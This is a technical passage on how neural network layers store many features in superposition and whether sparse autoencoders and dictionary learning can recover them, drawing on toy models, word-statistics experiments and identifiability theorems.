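All of the thresholds above assume that W is random. The estimates for one-step readers also assume that the active features are chosen independently of one another. To see what independence contributes, write g_j for the overlap ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ between feature i and feature j. The variance of the interference in the reading of feature i is

(the sum over j of g_j² Var(x_j)) + (the sum over all pairs j ≠ l of g_j g_l Cov(x_j, x_l)).

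If the features are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum vanishes. If k features always turn on and off together, each with strength 1 when on, the variance is proportional to (g_1 + … + g_k)². When the overlaps g_i have random signs, most of them still cancel, so being active together does not by itself increase the variance. When they are all positive and of size 1/√m, the variance is k times what it would be for independent features.

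In the running example, 1/√m is 1/64, a typical size for the overlap between two random directions. Suppose the 100 active features all overlap by +1/64 with each other and with feature 101, a related feature that is off. Feature 101 then gets a reading of 100/64 ≈ 1.56, whereas overlaps of the same size with random signs would give about 0.16. The 1.56 is the worst-case interference, k/√m, and it occurs every time the group is active.

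The active features get readings of 1 + 99/64 ≈ 2.55, so a cut-off of 2 would separate them from feature 101. But any of these features would have a reading of only 1 when active alone, so the same cut-off would miss it. A one-step reader with a fixed cut-off can therefore identify these features correctly when they are active as a group or when one is active alone, but not in both cases.

Basis pursuit handles this input well. In the test for a single input, the inner product of u with feature 101 is 1.56/2.55 ≈ 0.61, well below 1. The vector u is also shorter than it would be for random directions, so its inner products with unrelated features have a standard deviation of about 0.10 instead of 0.16. If the strengths all have the same sign, the input is easier to recover than 100 features with random directions. This may partly explain why word vectors beat random vectors on real documents.

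### Toy models with correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on two kinds of dependent features. In a correlated set, the features are either all active or all zero, and their strengths are independent when they are active. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

We can predict part of the result from the loss caused by storing two features in opposite directions. For independent features, this loss was p²/6 per feature. If the two are always active together, it rises to p/6, half the loss from ignoring them. The loss is zero if they are never active together, so opposite directions suit mutually exclusive features.

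The trained models followed this pattern. In models with two pairs of features in two dimensions, the members of each pair pointed in opposite directions when they were anti-correlated and were perpendicular when they were correlated. In a larger model with two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, so interference came mostly from the other set. If real networks did the same, the features active on a narrow range of inputs might hardly interfere with each other.

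Three correlated pairs don't fit into two dimensions in this way. When features were rare, the model placed all six in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, an arrangement it doesn't use for six independent features. As the features became more common, pairs started to merge, so that the model stored only the sum of the two strengths in each merged pair. One pair had merged when p was between about 0.05 and 0.15, and all three had merged when p was between 0.25 and 0.5.

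### Interference that helps

Those experiments suggest that networks keep correlated features apart if they can. In language models, however, features with related meanings often form clusters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) explains the clusters by showing that interference between correlated features can improve the reconstruction.

If two features always have the same strength s, and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension, then h = √2 s, and reading either feature gives exactly s. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other.

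More generally, the best linear autoencoder projects x onto the m directions in which the data vary most. If the data don't vary in any other direction, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference in reading i equals the missing part of the signal, (1 − ‖w_i‖²)x_i. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours this solution because its squared weights add up to m, whereas they add up to about n when the layer stores n features with directions of length about one and filters out the interference.

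Prieto and colleagues tested this with word statistics from a collection of Wikipedia text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words occurred in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues at various widths on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and principal component analysis of the raw word counts gave the same circle. A linear decoder trained on the months alone explained 98% of their variance, although none of their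 directions were perpendicular.

The word "Beatles" shows how context helps reconstruction. The model could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but explained more than half of its variance on real text. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. A negative bias keeps the output low when related words appear without "Beatles", so the ReLU still filters out some of the interference.

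Differences in the data help explain why Elhage and colleagues found perpendicular directions instead. In their correlated pairs, the two features' strengths vary independently once the pair is active, so merging a pair discards the difference between them, which accounts for an eighth of the pair's average squared strength. Prieto and colleagues point out that word data have many directions with little variance, so a model loses less by sharing directions. The arrangement also depends on the model's width. On artificial data with twelve features correlated in a circle, their ReLU model reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, arranged the features in opposite pairs between six and ten, and used perpendicular directions at twelve.

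Frequency also affects how the model stores a word. With 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the non-linear decoder to reach that cut-off. Different groups of words also became perpendicular at different widths, with the months doing so before the Roman numerals.

Clusters and circles don't prove that a layer stores features accurately. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still formed clusters by meaning. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to tell which of two US cities lies further north or east. No two cities were correlated in the training data, but the embeddings still contained a map of the country because the network had learned the coordinates that the task requires.

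### Guarantees for a matrix fitted to its inputs

For the two features that share one direction, a linear reading is exact on every training input. But the spark of W is 2, so h doesn't determine even a vector with a single active feature. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same h, and the linear reading returns (1/2, 1/2) for both. A guarantee for all k-sparse inputs is stricter than this layer needs for its usual inputs, and no recovery guarantee is possible for unusual inputs like these two.

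Restricting RIP to the supports that occur doesn't fully solve the problem. In this example, the only support contains both features, and W sends (1, −1), which has that support, to zero, so the restricted RIP still fails. The layer works because the features' strengths are correlated as well as their supports. A theorem that covered this layer would need assumptions about the whole distribution of x, and researchers don't know that distribution for a real network.

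Prieto and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure in their word model. Context improved the reconstruction of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contained it, because the word appears alongside terms like "barometric". In an unusual context, the model can't reconstruct "mbar". When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its output is only about 0.2 instead of 1. These results are for the model's own ReLU decoder, and a better decoder might recover more.

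In model-based compressed sensing, W is random and only the decoder assumes any structure. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues show that small departures from the assumed structure cause only small extra errors. If an input has no structure at all, the decoder can switch to ordinary basis pursuit. A trained layer lacks this fallback, because changing the decoder can't separate two directions that training has merged.

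## Can features be recovered when their directions are unknown?

In principle, sparse activations determine both the directions and the strengths of features, if the data contain enough different combinations of them. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are not guaranteed to recover either, and in tests on synthetic data they mostly learn the wrong directions.

The recovery guarantees assume that the decoder knows W, but someone studying a trained network must learn it from activation vectors. Barin Pacela and colleagues distinguish recovering x when W is known from identifying the dictionary W. On their own, the spark condition and RIP address only the first problem.

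Without sparsity, W can't be identified, because for any invertible n-by-n matrix M, the directions WM and the strengths M^(−1)x produce the same activations as W and x. Sparsity rules out most choices of M, since M^(−1)x usually has many non-zero entries. It can't rule out reordering or rescaling the features, but neither matters for interpretation.

### When sparse data determine the directions

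Barin Pacela and colleagues cite classical theorems by Hillar and Sommer and by Gribonval and others, which show that data identify W if they are sparse and varied enough. A simple theorem of this kind has three conditions:

- The spark of W is greater than 2k.
- For every set of k features, the data contain k + 1 activation vectors with exactly those features active.
- The strengths of the active features are independent draws from a continuous distribution.

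Suppose another matrix B with n columns also gives every activation vector a k-sparse code. Then, with probability one, B has the same columns as W, up to order and scale. The proof counts subspaces:

1. Any k columns of B span at most k dimensions. But k + 1 activation vectors that don't all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions. So k columns of B can account for at most k + 1 activation vectors, and for that many only if they all have the same support.
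2. B has as many sets of k columns as there are supports. To account for all the data, each set must therefore cover the k + 1 vectors of exactly one support. The subspaces spanned by k columns of B are then the same as those spanned by k columns of W.
3. Each column of B lies in a fraction k/n of these subspaces. A vector that mixes two or more columns of W lies in fewer. So each column of B is a multiple of a single column of W.

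With 100 features and ten active, these conditions require about 190 trillion activation vectors, and the running example would need more than 10^444. They are sufficient but far from necessary, since about 1,000 vectors were enough for 100 features in the experiments below. The theorem also gives no method for finding B.

Classical dictionary learning alternates between estimating the codes with the directions fixed, usually with an algorithm such as FISTA, and adjusting the directions with the codes fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the procedure can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

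### Two theorems about sparse autoencoders

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that training an SAE can recover the unknown directions. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse combination of n directions with non-negative strengths, where n can exceed m. Their algorithm adjusts each SAE neuron's bias during training so that the neuron activates rarely but never stops activating entirely. If the data fit this assumption and meet some further conditions, the algorithm recovers every direction. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an SAE training method, but they do not prove that a language model's activations meet the conditions.

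A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn the right feature directions and still estimate the features' strengths wrongly. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. They argue that if the features form antipodal pairs or polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error. The SAE then estimates the strengths as ReLU(W^T W x), which shrinks or loses features when several are active. They guarantee full recovery only in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time.

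One of their examples uses three directions at 120 degrees with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). This example illustrates the SAE's weakness poorly, because (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activations and no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. The earlier input (1, 0.4, 0) is a fairer test, because the ReLU sets its second feature to zero even though h determines x.

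The positive half of their result also applies only when every pair of directions has an inner product of zero or less. At most 2m such directions fit in m dimensions, so a layer with 4,096 neurons could hold at most 8,192 features under this condition.

Perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the features, so some pressure towards sparse codes is needed. Suppose four features point right, left, up and down in a plane. An SAE that uses these directions reconstructs every activation vector exactly, but so does one that uses them rotated by 45 degrees, which represents a single active feature as two. This is a counterexample to Cui and colleagues' further claim that the true directions are the only optimum when features are extremely rare.

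### One fixed map for every input

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. An SAE's encoder instead learns one map during training and applies it to every input, which is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's codes fall short of the optimal ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

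*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a linear map followed by ReLU can't always recover feature strengths exactly when the number of features n exceeds the layer's dimension m and two or more features can be active. The proof is short if strengths are non-negative and the encoder has no biases. Let M_ij be the encoder's reading for feature i, before the ReLU, when only feature j is active, with strength 1. Then M_ii must be 1. If features i and j are both active with strength 1, the reading for feature i is 1 + M_ij, which must also be 1, so M_ij = 0. M must therefore be the n-by-n identity matrix, which has rank n, but M has rank at most m.

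The theorem requires exact recovery of every sparse input and does not give the size of the gap on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that other theorems guarantee recovery with high probability for a one-step encoder whose weights start close to the true dictionary.

They measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. To score each method, they paired each learned feature with a true one and averaged the absolute correlations between their strengths. This score, the mean correlation, equals 1 if the method recovers all the features up to order and scale. Given the true directions, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the code for each input scored higher still. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE.

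This setting is hard even for a good decoder. When feature strengths can be positive or negative, basis pursuit's threshold for large matrices of this shape is about 3.1 active features per eight dimensions. But encoders with a hidden layer kept their advantage in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, which is well below the threshold.

### Tests with known features

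Barin Pacela and colleagues asked whether the encoder or the learned directions cause most of the error. They generated activations from a random Gaussian matrix W and k active features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

They also held out some combinations of features. Whenever feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A method that had learned to detect feature 1 only alongside features from the first half would therefore fail on the test data. To check for this failure, they trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to predict whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5.

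FISTA, given the true directions, served as a reference for the SAEs. In problems with 50 to 200 features, its recovery improved sharply at around 2k ln(n/k) dimensions. With 100 features and ten active, this is 46 dimensions, somewhat more than the Donoho–Tanner threshold of about 33 for large matrices and strengths of either sign. The small size of the problems and the fixed l1 penalty could explain the difference. The SAEs' recovery levelled off well below FISTA's, regardless of the number of dimensions.

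The experiments then varied one quantity at a time.

| What varied | FISTA with true directions | Classical dictionary learning | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features, from 50 to 10,000 (ten active, 5,000 samples) | Near-perfect at every size | Good up to about 500 features, then falls to a mean correlation of 0.3 | Codes no better than raw activations for predicting the label |
| Number of samples (100 features, ten active, 47 dimensions) | Near-perfect | Rises from 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples | Most stay at 0.35–0.45, and some get worse |
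| Number of active features (1,000 features) | Near-perfect | Beats a linear probe with up to ten active, then collapses | Best single feature falls towards chance on held-out combinations |

When dictionary learning worked, it also generalized to the held-out combinations. With up to 500 features, the classifier using its codes was about 92% accurate, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. When FISTA computed the codes from the true directions, accuracy was about 97%.

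Dictionary learning may have failed at 10,000 features because it had too little data. With 5,000 samples and ten active features in each, every feature is active only about five times. In the successful run with 100 features and 1,000 samples, each feature was active about 100 times. Barin Pacela and colleagues varied the number of samples only at 100 features, so their results don't show whether the algorithm would still fail at larger sizes with enough data.

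### Wrong directions or a weak encoder?

To test whether the error came mainly from the encoder or from the learned directions, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. If the encoder were the main problem, this should have removed most of the error. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, the mean correlation for the ReLU SAE rose only from about 0.25 to 0.4, while FISTA with the true directions reached about 0.95.

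Most of the gap therefore comes from the learned columns pointing in the wrong directions. Their lengths were about right, and rescaling them made no difference. When ten of 5,000 features were active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120, of which about one was correct.

The TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest readings, was an exception in small problems. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, yet about half of the features its encoder selected were wrong. FISTA with the same directions started at a mean correlation of 0.87 on the held-out combinations, so the encoder was a large part of the problem in this case. Five rounds of dictionary learning raised the correlation to 0.94, while dictionary learning from random directions needed about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The advantage of starting from the SAE's directions disappeared with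 5,000 features, where only 3% of the selected features were correct.

A weak encoder can also cause an SAE to learn bad directions, because training adjusts the two together. For example, suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart in a plane, and an SAE with no biases uses the same directions to encode and decode. If the SAE has the true directions and both features are active with strength 1, it reads each as 1.5, so the reconstruction is 50% too long. Two perpendicular directions, one on either side of the true pair, reconstruct every input exactly. The reconstruction error is therefore lower for the wrong directions, and only the pressure towards sparsity counteracts this. Replacing the encoder after training can't correct the directions the SAE has learned.

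Some evidence supports this explanation. In O'Neill and colleagues' small experiment, both sparse coding and the SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder learned directions about 10% more accurately than the ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues also argue that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the sparse-coding solutions that identifiability theorems describe. Barin Pacela and colleagues show that the finished SAE fails mainly because of its directions, but this doesn't rule out the encoder as the cause of those poor directions.

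A larger encoder can still fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. In a test with three features and two dimensions, Barin Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 neurons to the encoder. It recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly on the training combinations, but it assigned every input from the held-out combination to one of the training combinations. FISTA can't develop this bias toward training combinations, because its answer depends only on h and the dictionary.

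### Encoders that take several steps

Some SAEs use an iterative algorithm as their encoder. For example, at each step the matching-pursuit SAE mentioned earlier picks the direction whose inner product with what remains of h is largest.

Matching pursuit works well on the earlier example with four features in three dimensions, where the inactive feature 4 had a higher reading than the active feature 2. It picks feature 1 first. After it subtracts feature 1, the reading for feature 4 drops to zero and the reading for feature 2 stays at 0.4. It reaches the exact answer in two steps, whereas ISTA took about ten passes to remove the false feature.

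Matching pursuit doesn't revise the strengths it has already assigned. For the three directions at 120 degrees and x = (1, 0.4, 0), two steps give (0.8, 0.3, 0), which has the correct support, but both strengths are too low. FISTA adjusts all the strengths together. Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that it needs 100 to 300 passes, and learned ISTA 10 to 20. Matching pursuit needs only one step per active feature, but each step must wait for the one before, which makes poor use of graphics processors. Barin Pacela and colleagues think it is most useful for hierarchies of features, where it tends to select the broad feature first and the finer ones afterwards.

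On real language models, the measured gains from iterative encoders are small. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of dictionary on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature and tested how well a second copy could use the explanation to predict when the feature was active. An iterative encoder with 100 steps per batch did no better than the standard SAE; both had a median score of about 0.6. An encoder with one hidden layer scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't tuned the iterative method well, and can't yet explain why the hidden layer helped so much.

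Barin Pacela and colleagues tested classical dictionary learning on Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 directions and eight text-classification tasks. A classifier trained on its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, all three scored between 92.2% and 92.4%.

### How far do the synthetic results carry over?

The tests on language models don't measure recovery, because nobody knows the true features. A classifier can do well on codes that mix several features, and an explanation can predict when a learned feature is active even if the network never uses that feature. The Gemma tasks also didn't hold out any combinations of features. They show that sparse coding is practical with 16,384 directions and rank the methods in the same order as the synthetic tests, but they don't show which method's directions are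 closer to the true ones.

The synthetic problems are easier than the real one in some ways, because the activations contain no noise, the feature directions are random, and the researcher knows how many features there are. But they also have much less data, which makes them harder. By comparison, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 406 million tokens with about 36 active features each, so the average learned feature was active more than 800,000 times.

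Other evidence suggests that SAEs don't find a unique set of features in real models either. Chen and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that the features a TopK SAE learns depend heavily on the random seed. If two training runs on the same activations produce substantially different dictionaries, at least one of them differs from W by more than order and scale. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are right.

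### Are millions of features "within the bound"?

Researchers have trained very large dictionaries, including one with 16 million directions for GPT-4. We can use k log(n/k) to estimate whether the network could hold that many features, but the answer depends on three assumptions, which we can test on a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

The first is the number of active features. The table uses the Donoho–Tanner formula to give the maximum number of features that basis pursuit could handle with random directions and strengths of either sign.

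| Active features | Most features in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 trillion |
| 250 | 18 million |
| 500 | 215,000 |

A dictionary of 16 million features is therefore far within the limit at k = 100, only just within it at k = 250 and far outside it at k = 500. The number of features an SAE activates doesn't show which row applies, because that number depends on the method and the sparsity penalty. O'Neill and colleagues' three encoders used about 36, 31 and 19 active features on average for the same activations from one layer of GPT-2.

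Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough also depends on the constant in the formula. With 250 of 16 million features active, k ln(n/k) is about 2,770, so 4,096 dimensions are more than enough if the constant is 1, but a constant of 2 requires about 5,530.

The third assumption behind the figures in the table is that the directions are random and independent of the inputs, and that the decoder is basis pursuit with a known W. For a one-step readout of on/off features, the earlier estimate was only about 27 active features with a dictionary of this size.

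The bound also applies to the network's own features, whereas the researcher chooses the number of directions in an SAE. An SAE can split one feature into several or learn directions that match none. In Barin Pacela and colleagues' tests with ten of 100 features active, 47 dimensions were enough to recover the features almost perfectly when the true directions were known, but most SAEs still had a mean correlation below 0.5.
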